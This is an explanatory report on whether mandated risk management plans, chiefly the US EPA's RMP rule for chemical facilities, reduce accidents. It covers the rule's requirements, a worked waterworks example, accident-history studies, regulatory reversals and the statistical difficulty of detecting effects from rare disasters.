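# Do Mandated Risk Management Plans Reduce Accidents? Evidence from Hazardous Industries and Lessons for AI

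## What is a mandated risk management plan, and how is it supposed to prevent accidents?

A mandated risk management plan is a document that the law requires a firm to write if it runs a dangerous operation, describing what could go wrong and what the firm is doing about it. A government agency decides which firms must have a plan, what the plan must cover and how often the firm must renew it. The firm does the analysis and chooses most of the safety measures. Governments have required these plans for chemical plants, food processing, railways and mines. The main American example is the Risk Management Program rule (the RMP rule), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1996 for facilities that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals.

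The plan is the document a firm files, while the program is what the firm does in practice, such as inspections, training, and valve tests every few months. A plan can prevent accidents only by changing the program.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation into three types by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based regulation governs what the firm does, performance-based regulation governs the results, and management-based regulation governs the planning that comes before both. For example, a regulator that wants to stop chlorine leaking from waterworks could use a technology-based rule and order every plant to fit a particular automatic shut-off valve. With a performance-based rule, it could limit the chlorine that may cross the site boundary and let each plant decide how to stay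 under the limit. With a management-based rule, it could order each plant to find out for itself how chlorine might escape, decide what to do about it, write that down and carry it out.

In their account, a regulator's choice among these should depend on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about and how similar firms are, both to one another and over time. Where measurement is cheap, as with smoke from a chimney, a performance rule works well because each firm can look for the least costly way to comply. Where firms run similar equipment that changes slowly, the government can find a good technology once and require it everywhere. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where measurement is expensive and firms differ from one another or change quickly.

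Chemical safety is such a case. The RMP rule applies to oil refineries, paper mills, food manufacturers, farm suppliers, warehouses and water utilities, and no single device would suit them all. Safety is also hard to measure, since a plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may only have been lucky. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, add that chemical accidents often result from interactions inside an organisation that regulators can hardly foresee, and that managers know their own operations best.

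The approach is attractive because it uses that knowledge, but the firms that know most about a hazard are also the ones that would have to pay to remove it. Coglianese and Lazer therefore describe the benefits as potential, since they depend on whether the regulator can get firms to plan seriously and then carry out their plans. Some laws require only the planning. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow them. The RMP rule does require firms to carry out their programs.

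### From Bhopal to the rule of 1996

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such disasters. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. In 1990 Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required two agencies to act.

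The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to write a standard to protect workers from chemical accidents, and it published the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in February 1992. The standard's core is the process hazard analysis, a structured review in which a team asks what could go wrong in an industrial process and what would prevent it.

To protect people outside hazardous facilities, Congress told EPA to require every facility holding more than a set quantity of a listed substance to prepare and carry out a risk management plan. EPA published the list in 1994 and the RMP rule in June 1996, and the first plans were due on 21 June 1999. Congress had also told the agencies to coordinate, so the two sets of requirements overlap heavily. For the most hazardous processes, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the prevention part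 of the RMP rule is "fundamentally identical" to the PSM standard, and a firm subject to both can satisfy them with one system. The RMP rule also requires the firm to analyse how a release would affect its neighbours and to file a plan with the government.

EPA tightened the rule in January 2017, after an executive order that followed a 2013 explosion in West, Texas. It withdrew most of the new prevention requirements in 2019 and tightened the rule again in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed undoing much of the 2024 version, a change estimated to save industry $235 million to $240 million a year. It argued in part that it lacked specific data to show that some requirements "would reduce or have reduced the number of accidental releases".

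### What the rule requires

*Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), contains the text in force in mid-2026. The text has five main parts.

The firm first works out how far the harm from a worst-case release could reach. EPA defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity from a single vessel or pipe that gives the greatest "distance to an endpoint". This is the distance a toxic cloud, heat or a blast would travel before brief exposure was no longer likely to cause serious injury. EPA sets the assumptions so that results are comparable. For a toxic gas, the firm must assume that the vessel's entire contents escape at ground level in ten minutes, into very stable air with a wind of 1.5 metres per second. It may count passive safeguards such as a containment wall, but not alarms, pumps or automatic valves. It then draws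 a circle with the distance to the endpoint as its radius, estimates how many people live inside and notes any schools and hospitals. Most firms must also describe at least one milder and more likely release, for which they may assume ordinary weather and count safeguards that need power or people to work. Firms don't have to estimate the probability of either kind of release.

In the **five-year accident history**, the firm lists every release from the process that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm, evacuation or sheltering off site. For each release, it gives the quantity, the cause if known, and what it changed afterwards. The list excludes near misses, but the firm must start investigating within 48 hours any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release.

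The **prevention program** is the part of the plan meant to stop accidents, rather than describe them or limit the damage. The firm gathers safety information on its chemicals and equipment, analyses the hazards, writes operating procedures, trains its operators, inspects and maintains the equipment, audits itself and investigates incidents.

To prepare for an emergency, the firm agrees with local emergency planners and the fire service on who does what if a hazardous chemical is released. Firms whose own employees would respond need a full response program with exercises. Other firms may rely on outside responders if the community's emergency plan covers the site, for toxic substances, or if they have coordinated with the fire department, for flammable ones.

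Finally, the firm submits one plan for the whole site. eCFR's *Risk Management Plan* lists the contents, much of which is data: substances and quantities, accident scenarios, past accidents, major hazards, controls in use, and the dates of the latest hazard analysis, audit and training review. The process hazard analysis itself stays with the firm. A signatory certifies that the plan is accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The firm can operate without waiting for EPA to approve the plan, unlike an operator under the "safety case" regimes in some other countries.

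How much of this a firm must do depends on the program level of each process:

| Level | Which processes | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No release with serious off-site harm in five years, and no public place within reach of the worst case | Worst-case scenario, accident history, coordination with responders, filing; no prevention program |
| Program 2 | Everything that fits neither of the other levels | All five parts, with a lighter prevention program and a simpler "hazard review" |
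| Program 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either under the PSM standard or in a listed industry such as refining | All five parts, with a full process hazard analysis and formal review of every significant change before it happens |

### The renewal cycle

People often describe the RMP rule as a five-year rule, but it sets several clocks that run separately.

| Task | At least every |
|---|---|
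| Update and refile the whole plan | 5 years |
| Redo the off-site analysis | 5 years |
| Update and revalidate the process hazard analysis (or hazard review) | 5 years |
| Audit compliance with the prevention program | 3 years |
| Give operators refresher training | 3 years |
| Certify that operating procedures are current (Program 3) | 1 year |
| Coordinate with local responders and test the notification system | 1 year |

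Some events force the firm to refile the plan early:

- A listed substance passes the threshold quantity in a new process, or a new listed substance does so in a process that the rule already covers. The firm must refile by the day that happens.
- EPA adds a substance to the list. The firm has three years.
- A change at the site requires a revised hazard analysis, or moves a process to a different program level. The firm has six months.
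- A change could be expected to at least double or halve the distance to the endpoint. The firm again has six months, to redo the off-site analysis and refile.

Each of these early updates restarts the five-year filing period, but an accident does not. After a reportable accident, the firm has six months to add it to the accident history and report on its investigation. EPA's *After a reportable accident, do I have to revise my RMP?* gives the example of a firm that filed a new plan only two months before its accident and must still make these updates. The accident alone does not require the firm to refile the whole plan. From May 2027, the 2024 amendments would also require an independent outside audit after any reportable accident, but EPA now proposes to drop or cut back this provision, among others.

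### One waterworks through a full cycle

Imagine a private water company that disinfects a town's supply with chlorine gas. It keeps two one-ton cylinders in the same room, one feeding the water and one in reserve. Together they hold 4,000 pounds. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, according to an EPA regional letter that SAFTENG's *EPA Region 1 Letter to Drinking Water and WWTPs regarding Chlorine* reproduces, and EPA counts separate vessels as one process if a single release could involve both. So the RMP rule applies. The PSM standard applies as well, which puts the works in Program 3. (A works run by the town itself, in a state where workplace safety law does not reach municipal employees, would normally fall in Program 2.)

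Before the second cylinder arrives, the company assembles a team for the process hazard analysis. By law, the team must include someone who knows the method and an employee who knows this particular process, in this case the operator who changes the cylinders. The team goes through a list of what-if questions. When they consider a failure of the connector between the cylinder and the feed line, the operator mentions that the connectors corrode faster than the manual indicates. The team recommends replacing them every year and installing a detector that shuts the cylinder valve when it senses gas.

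The company must now resolve the recommendations, document how it did so and set a written schedule for any work. The rule doesn't require it to choose the detector with the valve over a cheaper detector that only sounds an alarm. It chooses the valve and files its plan, giving a date eight months away under "expected date of completion." The plan's worst case is one cylinder emptying in ten minutes, which releases 200 pounds of chlorine a minute. The company can't count the valve in that scenario because the valve needs power to work, but it may count it in the milder scenario. The works is no safer when EPA receives the plan than it was before, because the valve has not yet been installed.

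In the third year the company audits itself. The auditor has to know the process but can be a company employee. She finds that nobody has tested the shut-off valve since the technician who used to do it left. The company assigns the job to someone else and records the correction.

In the fourth year the company decides to replace the cylinders with a single ten-ton tank. It must review the change beforehand and update the hazard analysis. The worst-case release rises to 2,000 pounds a minute, ten times the old rate, and the circle on the map grows enough that the company must refile within six months. The next filing is then due within five years.

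For any of this to prevent a leak, somebody first had to notice the hazard, which depended on an operator being in the room and speaking up. The company then had to choose a measure that dealt with the hazard, install it, and keep it working for as long as the chlorine was there. A failure at any of these four steps undoes the others, so a valve that is never tested may be no better than no valve. If, purely for illustration, each step has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Companies also have business reasons to avoid an explosion or a poisoned neighbourhood, so the mandate should be credited only with the steps that a company would not have taken without it.

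The filed plan documents some of these steps better than others. It lists the hazards the company identified, the controls it reports having, and when it last inspected or tested equipment. EPA cannot tell from the plan whether the company missed a hazard or whether a valve closed when tested. Someone has to visit the site to find out, or wait for the accident record.

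## Did chemical accidents fall after the United States required the plans?

Reported accidents at facilities under the RMP rule fell from about 190 a year between 2000 and 2002 to 81 in 2023. It is much less clear how many accidents the plans prevented, because the rule took effect at every eligible facility at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. The American record is still useful for some narrower questions, starting with whether the results matched regulators' forecasts.

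### The forecasts

In 1992 OSHA projected that its PSM standard would cut the risk of process accidents by 80% in its sixth to tenth years, avoiding 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses annually. When EPA prepared the RMP rule four years later, it thought this optimistic and lowered the figure to 50%. EPA had little evidence for estimating what its own rule would add, since the PSM standard does not require firms to report their accidents to OSHA, so it reasoned from spending. Firms buy the most effective safety measures first, and each further dollar prevents less. EPA expected the RMP rule to cost firms about as much as the PSM standard had. It assumed that if the first round of spending removed half the damage, an equal second round would remove half of what was left, or another 25% of the original total.

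Together the two rules would therefore prevent 75% of the damage, with the RMP rule accounting for 25 percentage points. EPA valued the RMP rule's benefits at $174 million a year and its costs at $97 million, in 1996 dollars. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) later compared these forecasts with the results in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*. They call the 25% figure very rough but understandable given the lack of data, and note that an industry group, Organization Resource Counselors, supported it at the time.

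The forecast also assumed that 66,060 facilities would file plans, but only 15,145 did in the first round. If benefits and costs fell in proportion, EPA's estimate would be about $40 million a year in benefits and $22 million in costs.

### What happened at 10,446 facilities

The study came from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania under an agreement with EPA, and one of its five main authors was an EPA engineer. It uses the five-year accident histories that firms must include in their plans. Most facilities filed their first plan by the deadline of June 1999 and their second by June 2004. The first history therefore covers roughly the five years before firms had to comply with the RMP rule, and the second roughly the five years after. (The "before" period is not free of regulation, since the PSM standard already applied to many of these facilities.)

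Kleindorfer and colleagues followed the 10,446 facilities that filed plans in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005 and were still registered at the end of 2005. If they had instead compared all the facilities that filed in each period, the closure of a few accident-prone plants could have looked like a safety improvement at the rest.

| At the same 10,446 facilities | First filing (1999–2000) | Second filing (2004–2005) | Change |
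|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 1,477 | 1,160 | −21.5% |
| Accidents with a reportable consequence | 1,139 | 894 | −21.5% |
| Accidents that injured workers | 761 | 540 | −29.0% |
| Accidents with off-site consequences | 325 | 305 | −6.2% |
| On-site injuries | 1,667 | 1,447 | −13.2% |
| Deaths | 32 | 47 | +46.9% |
| On-site property damage | $891 million | $825 million | −7.5% |

The fall in total accidents is far too large to be chance. About 70% of it (221 of 317) comes from accidents that injured workers. Off-site consequences had barely changed five years after firms had to comply, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Accidents that forced an evacuation went from 127 to 123, and those that made neighbours shelter indoors went from 81 to 85. There were too few deaths for a statistical test. This is an awkward result for the RMP rule in particular, because Congress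 had made OSHA responsible for protecting workers and EPA responsible for protecting people outside the plants.

The 21.5% drop that firms reported may be less than half of what EPA forecast. EPA expected the RMP rule to cut damage by 25% of its level before the PSM standard. If the PSM standard had already removed half of that damage by the late 1990s, as EPA assumed, the RMP rule was supposed to halve what remained, a 50% fall measured from the first filing. Kleindorfer and colleagues say the forecast "was not far off" for accident rates and on-site harm, but that may be generous because 21.5% is close only to the 25% figure.

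On the other hand, the raw numbers may understate the improvement. Facilities were handling more dangerous material in the second period. The study scores each facility by counting how many times the legal threshold for each listed chemical would have to double to reach the quantity on site, then adding up the counts. Doubling the stock of one chemical therefore adds one point. The average score rose from 6.12 to 6.50. Earlier work in the same project had found that this score strongly predicted accidents, yet accidents fell. American chemical output also grew by about a quarter between 1996 and 2005. Some facilities may also have opened partway through the first five-year period, in which case the study underestimates the accident rate for those years.

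The study also leaves out firms that no longer had to file, because it covers only facilities that filed twice. The number of facilities filing fell from 15,145 to 12,065 between the two rounds, in large part because firms cut their stocks below the threshold or changed to safer materials. Some waterworks, for example, stopped using chlorine gas, which made their towns safer than any plan could. The study can't count that gain. Facilities told the researchers that they calculated their quantities in different ways, and some that should have filed may not have, so the size of the gain is hard to estimate.

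### Why the measured benefit came out near zero

To compare the results with EPA's forecast, Kleindorfer and colleagues converted the change in harm between the two filings into dollars. They valued a death at $5.4 million and a worker's injury at $19,000, as EPA had in its 1996 analysis.

| Over five years, 1996 dollars | Change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 15 more | −$81.0 million |
| On-site injuries | 220 fewer | +$4.2 million |
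| On-site property damage | $66.4 million less | +$66.4 million |
| Total | | −$10.4 million |

That is a loss of about $2 million a year, or $2.7 million in 2007 dollars. Firms spent an estimated $23.4 million a year on compliance, also in 2007 dollars. The researchers conclude that the measurable annual benefits were "close to zero", and including off-site harm would not alter this because that harm had hardly changed.

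The result depends on the number of deaths, which rose from 32 to 47 between the two filings. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 170 people, accounts for the whole increase. Without those deaths, the calculation would show a benefit of about $19.5 million a year in 2007 dollars, even with the property damage from the explosion still counted. One accident therefore determines whether ten years of data from more than 10,000 facilities show no benefit or a benefit almost as large as the cost.

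The Texas City explosion belongs in the data because the RMP rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, and Kleindorfer and colleagues refuse to treat it as an outlier. But a five-year count of deaths is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because it depends so much on when one disaster happens. If the explosion had happened in 1998, the same method would have suggested that the rule saved many lives.

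The sum also compares the second period with the first, when it should compare it with what would have happened in the second period without the rule. If accidents would otherwise have grown along with output and stocks, the benefit is larger than the table shows. The researchers say that estimating this would take separate studies of each industry, since output grew at different rates.

### Did accidents fall, or reports of accidents?

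A firm decides for itself whether an accident belongs in its plan. It can't easily leave out a death or an evacuation that the neighbours remember. But whether a cut hand needed "medical treatment", or whether a damaged pump counts as "significant" property damage, is a judgement made by whoever fills in the form. As managers learned how other firms read the rule, they may have stopped reporting small incidents that they would have listed in 1999.

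The pattern of the decline fits this suspicion. Accidents with on-site consequences fell by 22%, while those with off-site consequences, where firms have the least discretion, fell by 6%. Accidents that only injured workers, damaged on-site property or both accounted for 230 of the 245 fewer accidents with consequences. Kleindorfer and colleagues also cite research that attributed 83% of a large national decline in OSHA's general injury statistics to a change in record-keeping rules.

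Other evidence suggests that firms did not become choosier about which accidents they reported. If they had, reports of accidents that caused only on-site property damage should have dropped sharply, because managers decide for themselves how much damage is significant. These reports fell only from 128 to 119. The researchers also looked for signs that firms were hiding harm in 85 accidents listed as having no consequences. They judged that firms had probably classified 58 correctly and 3 wrongly, and couldn't tell for the other 24. They found no systematic bias.

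A third possibility is that the plants became safer for their workers without having fewer explosions or leaks. Many firms were automating their processes and moving operators into better-protected control rooms. This would reduce injuries to workers without changing the risk to neighbours, which also matches the data. A safety program might prompt such changes, but so might the wish to save on labour. The study concludes that changed reporting could reasonably explain at least some of the decline, but that the data cannot show how much.

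The researchers think the results were modest because the regulations had failed to make firms run effective safety systems. They suspect that many, if not most, firms that have accidents lack such a system in practice, whatever their documents contain. The alternative explanation is that such systems prevent fewer accidents than experts believed. Choosing between the two would require good data on how well each firm carries out its program, which the researchers say did not exist. By then EPA had lowered its expectations, and its strategic plan aimed to cut the number of accidents by 5% between 2003 and 2011.

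### The record since 2014

Reportable accidents fell in later years, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA's February 2026 proposal. The number of registered facilities also fell, but by much less.

| Year | Reportable accidents | Registered facilities | Accidents per 100 facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 174 | 12,000–14,000 | 1.2–1.5 |
| 2001 | 188 | 12,000–14,000 | 1.3–1.6 |
| 2002 | 201 | 12,000–14,000 | 1.4–1.7 |
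| 2014 | 147 | 12,396 | 1.19 |
| 2023 | 81 | 11,510 | 0.70 |

The first three rows come from Kleindorfer and colleagues, who give two different approximate totals for facilities in those years. The last two come from EPA and are also uncertain, because the proposal gives 147 and 81 once as the totals for all registered facilities and once as the totals for Program 3 facilities, which face the strictest requirements. If the second description is right, the rate for all facilities is higher than the table shows. The general level is at least consistent with EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), which put the usual number of accidents at about 100 a year.

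Accidents with off-site consequences are the best check on whether this decline is just a change in reporting, since they are the hardest to leave out. EPA counts 335 of them between 2014 and 2023, or about 33 a year. The Wharton study found 305 in its second five-year period, about 61 a year, among a smaller group of facilities. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different analyses of the same database. Still, a drop of almost half is hard to explain by changes in reporting, and it is the strongest sign in the American data that chemical facilities became safer.

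The national decline in accidents is stronger evidence that facilities became safer than that the plans made them safer. Most of the decline came after the Wharton study's second period, when many of the facilities had already been filing plans for years. The prevention requirements also hardly changed between 2014 and 2023, because EPA withdrew most of its 2017 additions in 2019 and the 2024 additions came after that period. Firms may have slowly become better at running the programs that the 1996 rule required. They may also have bought better sensors or closed old units for reasons unrelated to the rule. The national totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

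### A second count that went up

While EPA's count was falling, accident reports to the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, rose 58%, from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. The director of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that publicised the rise, said serious accidents were "becoming an almost daily occurrence", though 131 a year is about one every three days. The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry noted that the board's database does not show a single cause for the increase.

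The two agencies count different things:

| | EPA's accident histories | Chemical Safety Board reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Registered facilities with a listed chemical above its threshold | Any fixed site, whether or not the chemical is on EPA's list |
| Consequences that count | Any death, an injury that needs medical treatment, significant on-site damage, or off-site harm, evacuation or sheltering | Any death, an injury that leads to a hospital stay, or damage of at least $1 million |
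| Deadline | Six months | Eight hours |
| Years | 1994 onwards | 2020 onwards |

EPA counts an ammonia leak that sends one worker to a clinic and keeps a street's residents indoors for an hour, but the board does not. If combustible dust explodes at a furniture factory and puts someone in hospital, the board counts it and EPA normally does not. So accidents can fall at the facilities with plans while rising elsewhere.

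The board's count may also have risen partly because the reporting system is new. Firms have had to report only since 2020, and they usually take some years to learn about a new duty. The $1 million limit is also not adjusted for inflation, so an accident of the same size was more likely to cross it in 2025 than in 2021. EPA's count has the opposite weakness, because accidents that firms report late or never make the latest year look safer than it was. The two series overlap only from 2020 to 2023, and the strongest claims on each side rely on years that the other count does not cover. EPA's figures end in 2023, so they cannot show whether accidents at the facilities it covers have risen since then.

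### One decline, opposite conclusions

EPA has revised the RMP rule three times since 2017 and is working on a fourth revision. The accident record was part of the argument each time, and the agency has drawn very different conclusions from it.

The 2017 rule required more firms to investigate the root causes of accidents, hire outside auditors and study safer technologies. In 2019 EPA withdrew most of these requirements, partly because accident rates in places that already had similar ones, such as New Jersey, were no lower than the national rate. EPA preferred to inspect facilities that had accidents and impose extra measures case by case. The 2024 rule went back to general requirements. EPA now held that New Jersey had too few accidents for a meaningful comparison, and it gave more weight to case studies and the views of accident investigators. In its impact analysis, EPA described the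 existing rules as effective but argued that major accidents were still happening and that firms should do more to prevent them. The new requirements would cost an estimated $257 million a year. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for Review National Association of Chemical Distributors v. EPA* (2024), trade groups including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

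The 2026 proposal also holds that the existing rules work, but concludes instead that the 2024 requirements add cost without a demonstrated benefit. EPA says the fall from 147 accidents to 81 makes it "clear" that many facilities already had successful prevention programs. It also cites the 662 refineries and chemical plants that the 2024 rule would require to adopt a safer measure, about 72% of which had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023.

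That last figure is weak evidence that prevention programs work, because accidents are rare and most facilities go five years without one whether their program is good or bad. Even in the five years before firms had to comply with the RMP rule, at least 89% of the facilities in the Wharton study had no accident with reportable consequences.

The 662 facilities also have a much worse record than the rest. They had 35 accidents in 2023, or 5.3 per 100 facilities, compared with 0.70 per 100 for all registered facilities. They make up under 6% of registered facilities but had 27% of the accidents with off-site consequences between 2014 and 2023. Their accidents fell by 30% over that period, while the national total fell by 45%. Part of this gap exists because a refinery or chemical plant can get on the list by having had a recent accident. EPA is right that most accidents with off-site consequences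 happened at other facilities. But based on its numbers, the 2024 rule seems to have been aimed at the places where accidents are most common.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff that criticizes the proposal, argues in *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) that accident data from before the 2024 measures took effect cannot show whether those measures work or are needed. The data clearly cannot show whether the measures work. It is more debatable whether the data can show a need for them, since a large fall under the old rules leaves fewer accidents for new rules to prevent. The group responds that 335 accidents with off-site consequences in ten years are too many to call the existing programs broadly successful.

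The California Attorney General (2026), counterparts in more than a dozen other states, and the attorney for Harris County, Texas, argued in May that EPA had not shown a sufficient basis for revising the 2024 rule. The environmental law group Earthjustice and its allies stress that, by their count, more than 177 million Americans live within reach of a worst-case release. That figure shows how much damage a failure could do but not how often failures happen, so it can't settle whether the existing programs work.

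An EPA spokesperson defended the agency's analysis as "rigorous" in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), and said the agency was working towards a final rule in late 2026. The proposal was still not final on 7 August, when the law firm Spencer Fane, in a note to clients titled *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), also expected a final rule later in the year. Until a final rule is issued, the 2024 rule stands, and most of its new prevention requirements are due on 10 May 2027. If EPA withdraws them before that date, there will never be accident figures to judge them by.

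## Why is it so hard to tell whether a plan prevents disasters?

Even when a rule stays in force long enough to produce accident data, the data rarely show what the rule achieved. Some of the difficulty comes from how the United States introduced the RMP rule and collected the data. The hardest problem, which would affect any rule of this kind, is that major accidents are rare.

### What blurs the accident record

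The RMP rule covers every facility that holds enough of a listed chemical, so the only facilities without plans have smaller stocks or different chemicals. That makes them a poor comparison group, and EPA also has no accident histories for them, because only firms that file plans have to list their past accidents. Some firms probably also started complying early, since they had three years between the rule and the deadline. Any accidents they prevented in that time lower the "before" count and make the rule's effect look smaller.

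Production and stocks also change. Chemical output rose by about a quarter between 1996 and 2005, so a constant number of accidents would have meant 20% fewer per ton. Accident rates per facility and per ton may therefore show different trends. The plans don't show how much production changed, because they record the largest quantity on site, which can stay the same while the amount passing through the plant doubles.

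The register shrank by about a fifth between the first two rounds of filing. EPA gets no further accident histories from facilities that leave it, whether they removed the hazard, closed or failed to file. Their departure can badly distort the totals because a few facilities have a large share of the accidents. The American Chemistry Council counted 1,517 reportable accidents at 1,008 facilities between 2004 and 2013, in an analysis that EPA checked and relied on in 2019. Fewer than 2% of all facilities had more than one accident, but they accounted for nearly half the total. If all 12,500 or so facilities had run the same risk, only about 85 would have had more than one accident by chance, accounting for about 11% of the total. In a small state, the closure of one bad plant could halve the accident count, with or without a new rule.

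Changes in reporting can hide a real improvement or create a false one. A firm that takes its program seriously will probably keep better records, and may report small accidents that a careless firm never writes down. Counts for the most recent years are also too low at first because some reports arrive late, though in 2018 EPA expected late reports to add only slightly to the 94 accidents it had counted for 2017.

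Finally, a few disasters account for much of the harm. Only four accidents between 2004 and 2013 each caused $80 million or more in on-site damage, but together they caused at least 15% of the $2.1 billion total. The harm is even more concentrated at the 43 refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, in a process called alkylation. Six of them had 89% of the group's accident costs between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA. That averages roughly $200 million for each of the six and $4 million for each of the others.

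### How many accidents would a test need?

A state with stricter rules than its neighbours could supply the missing comparison group, but it would have far fewer accidents to count. The country has had about 100 reportable accidents a year. If a national rule cut accidents by a quarter, a regulator who knew that average exactly would have a more than 80% chance of detecting the drop within a year. Detecting the same percentage drop in one state could take decades.

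Even if a regulator knows that a state averages exactly two accidents a year in the long run, the number in any one year will vary. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* accidents is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). With an average of two, there is about a 14% chance of no accidents in a year and about a 14% chance of four or more, even though the underlying risk is the same.

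Now the state adopts a new rule. Without it, the state would expect six accidents over the next three years. Before crediting the rule, a statistician would usually want a count so low that luck alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. This is called a one-sided 5% test because it looks only for a fall. With an average of six, the chance of two or fewer accidents is 6.2%, which is just too high, and the chance of one or none is 1.7%. So the state would need to have no more than one accident in three years to pass the test.

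If the rule has halved the accident rate, the state now averages three accidents in three years. The chance of one or none is then e^(−3) × (1 + 3), or about 20%, so the test would miss the reduction about 80% of the time.

| Years of data | Accidents expected without the rule | Most the state can have and pass | Chance of passing if the rule halves the rate | Chance of passing if the rule cuts the rate by a quarter |
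|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 44% | 13% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 79% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 29 | 98% | 48% |

The last column is probably more realistic, since EPA itself forecast that the RMP rule would prevent about a quarter of the damage. Even after 20 years, the test would miss an effect of that size about half the time.

These figures also overstate how well the test works, because a real regulator has to estimate the old average from past accidents, which vary by chance too. If it compares ten years before the rule with ten years after, the 79% falls to about 50%. When accidents are few, states that pass the test also appear to have improved more than they really have. A state that passes after three years has had at most one accident when six were expected, which looks like a fall of at least 83% even if the true fall was 50%.

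### New Jersey, read two ways

EPA ran into this problem with New Jersey. Since 2008 the state has required its facilities to consider inherently safer technology, which the federal RMP rule did not require. This means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of guarding against it, for example by storing less of a toxic chemical. New Jersey's facilities were also under the RMP rule, so comparing them with the rest of the country could show whether a stricter plan requirement works better than the ordinary one, but not whether plans work better than no plans.

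In 2019 EPA fitted trend lines to accident counts for 2008 to 2016. Accidents fell by 1.7% a year in New Jersey and 4.1% a year nationally. After EPA adjusted for the number of facilities, the declines were about 2% and 3.3%. EPA took this as a sign that a national requirement to consider safer technology was unlikely to reduce accidents much, though it acknowledged that firms might already have been considering it voluntarily.

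The gap between a 1.7% and a 4.1% annual decline amounts to very few accidents. If New Jersey had started with two accidents a year, a steady 4.1% decline would give about 15 accidents over nine years, and a 1.7% decline about 17. The difference is less than two accidents, while chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about four in either direction.

The figures on severity are no more useful. From 2004 onwards, accidents in New Jersey caused nine injuries, $23.1 million in property damage, three off-site hospital stays and 80 evacuations. All of this except one injury happened in 2008 or later. It is more likely that a handful of bad accidents happened to fall in those years than that the requirement made accidents worse.

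EPA now says that by 2022 it had decided that zero to two accidents a year in the relevant New Jersey industries were too few to judge by. Statistically, the 2022 position is the better one. Even at two accidents a year, a requirement that prevented a quarter of them would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing the test after ten years. But the New Jersey data don't support the requirement either, because they fit one that did nothing about as well as one that prevented a quarter of accidents. The decision therefore has to rest on other evidence, or on who should bear the burden of proof.

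In 2019, EPA had applied the same caution to a result that pointed the other way. Accidents had fallen in Contra Costa County, California, after it adopted a strict safety ordinance in 1998. EPA warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because the ordinance and a similar one in the city of Richmond covered only eight facilities. It called New Jersey, with about ten times as many facilities, the "more valid experiment". But at the 2014 national accident rate, even 80 facilities would have only about one accident a year.

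### Can everyday injuries stand in for disasters?

Researchers can get around the small number of major accidents by counting ordinary injuries such as burns, falls and strains, which firms record and which are more common. A plant with 400 workers and an injury rate typical of larger chemical facilities has about 14 injuries a year. If a safety program halved that number, the same one-sided test would have about a 60% chance of detecting the change within a year. But counting injuries would help only if plants with few everyday injuries also have few major accidents.

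Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (OII stands for occupational illnesses and injuries). They matched the injury rates that 1,086 facilities reported to OSHA between 1996 and 2000 with the accident histories the same facilities filed under the RMP rule. They looked separately at accidents that injured people and at accidents that caused a death, an evacuation or sheltering, environmental damage, or property damage of at least $100,000.

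After adjusting for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between everyday injury rates and either type of accident. Before that adjustment, facilities that had an accident in the second group had 24% fewer everyday injuries than the rest. The reason was the type of plant. Poultry processors, for example, injure many workers but hold relatively small amounts of listed chemicals, while the opposite is true of petrochemical plants.

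Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year had more accidents that hurt people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of chemical accidents, and give only limited support to the idea that a high rate is a warning sign. Only 53 of the matched facilities had an accident in the more serious category, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

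The researchers point out that a firm that reduces everyday injuries soon pays less in workers' compensation, while the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may be decades away. A firm can therefore get good at preventing injuries without getting good at preventing explosions, so the link between the two is probably weak.

BP's Texas City refinery is the best-known example. After the 2005 explosion there, an independent panel led by James Baker reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. Elliott and colleagues quote a passage in which the panel found that BP had made significant progress in reducing personal injuries and mistook this for evidence that its chemical processes were safe. The injury figures, together with a poor understanding of process safety, gave the company "a false sense of confidence". A regulator that judged safety programs by injury rates could have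 made the same mistake. Injury rates are still a fair measure of whether a rule protects workers from ordinary harm, which many studies of safety rules test.

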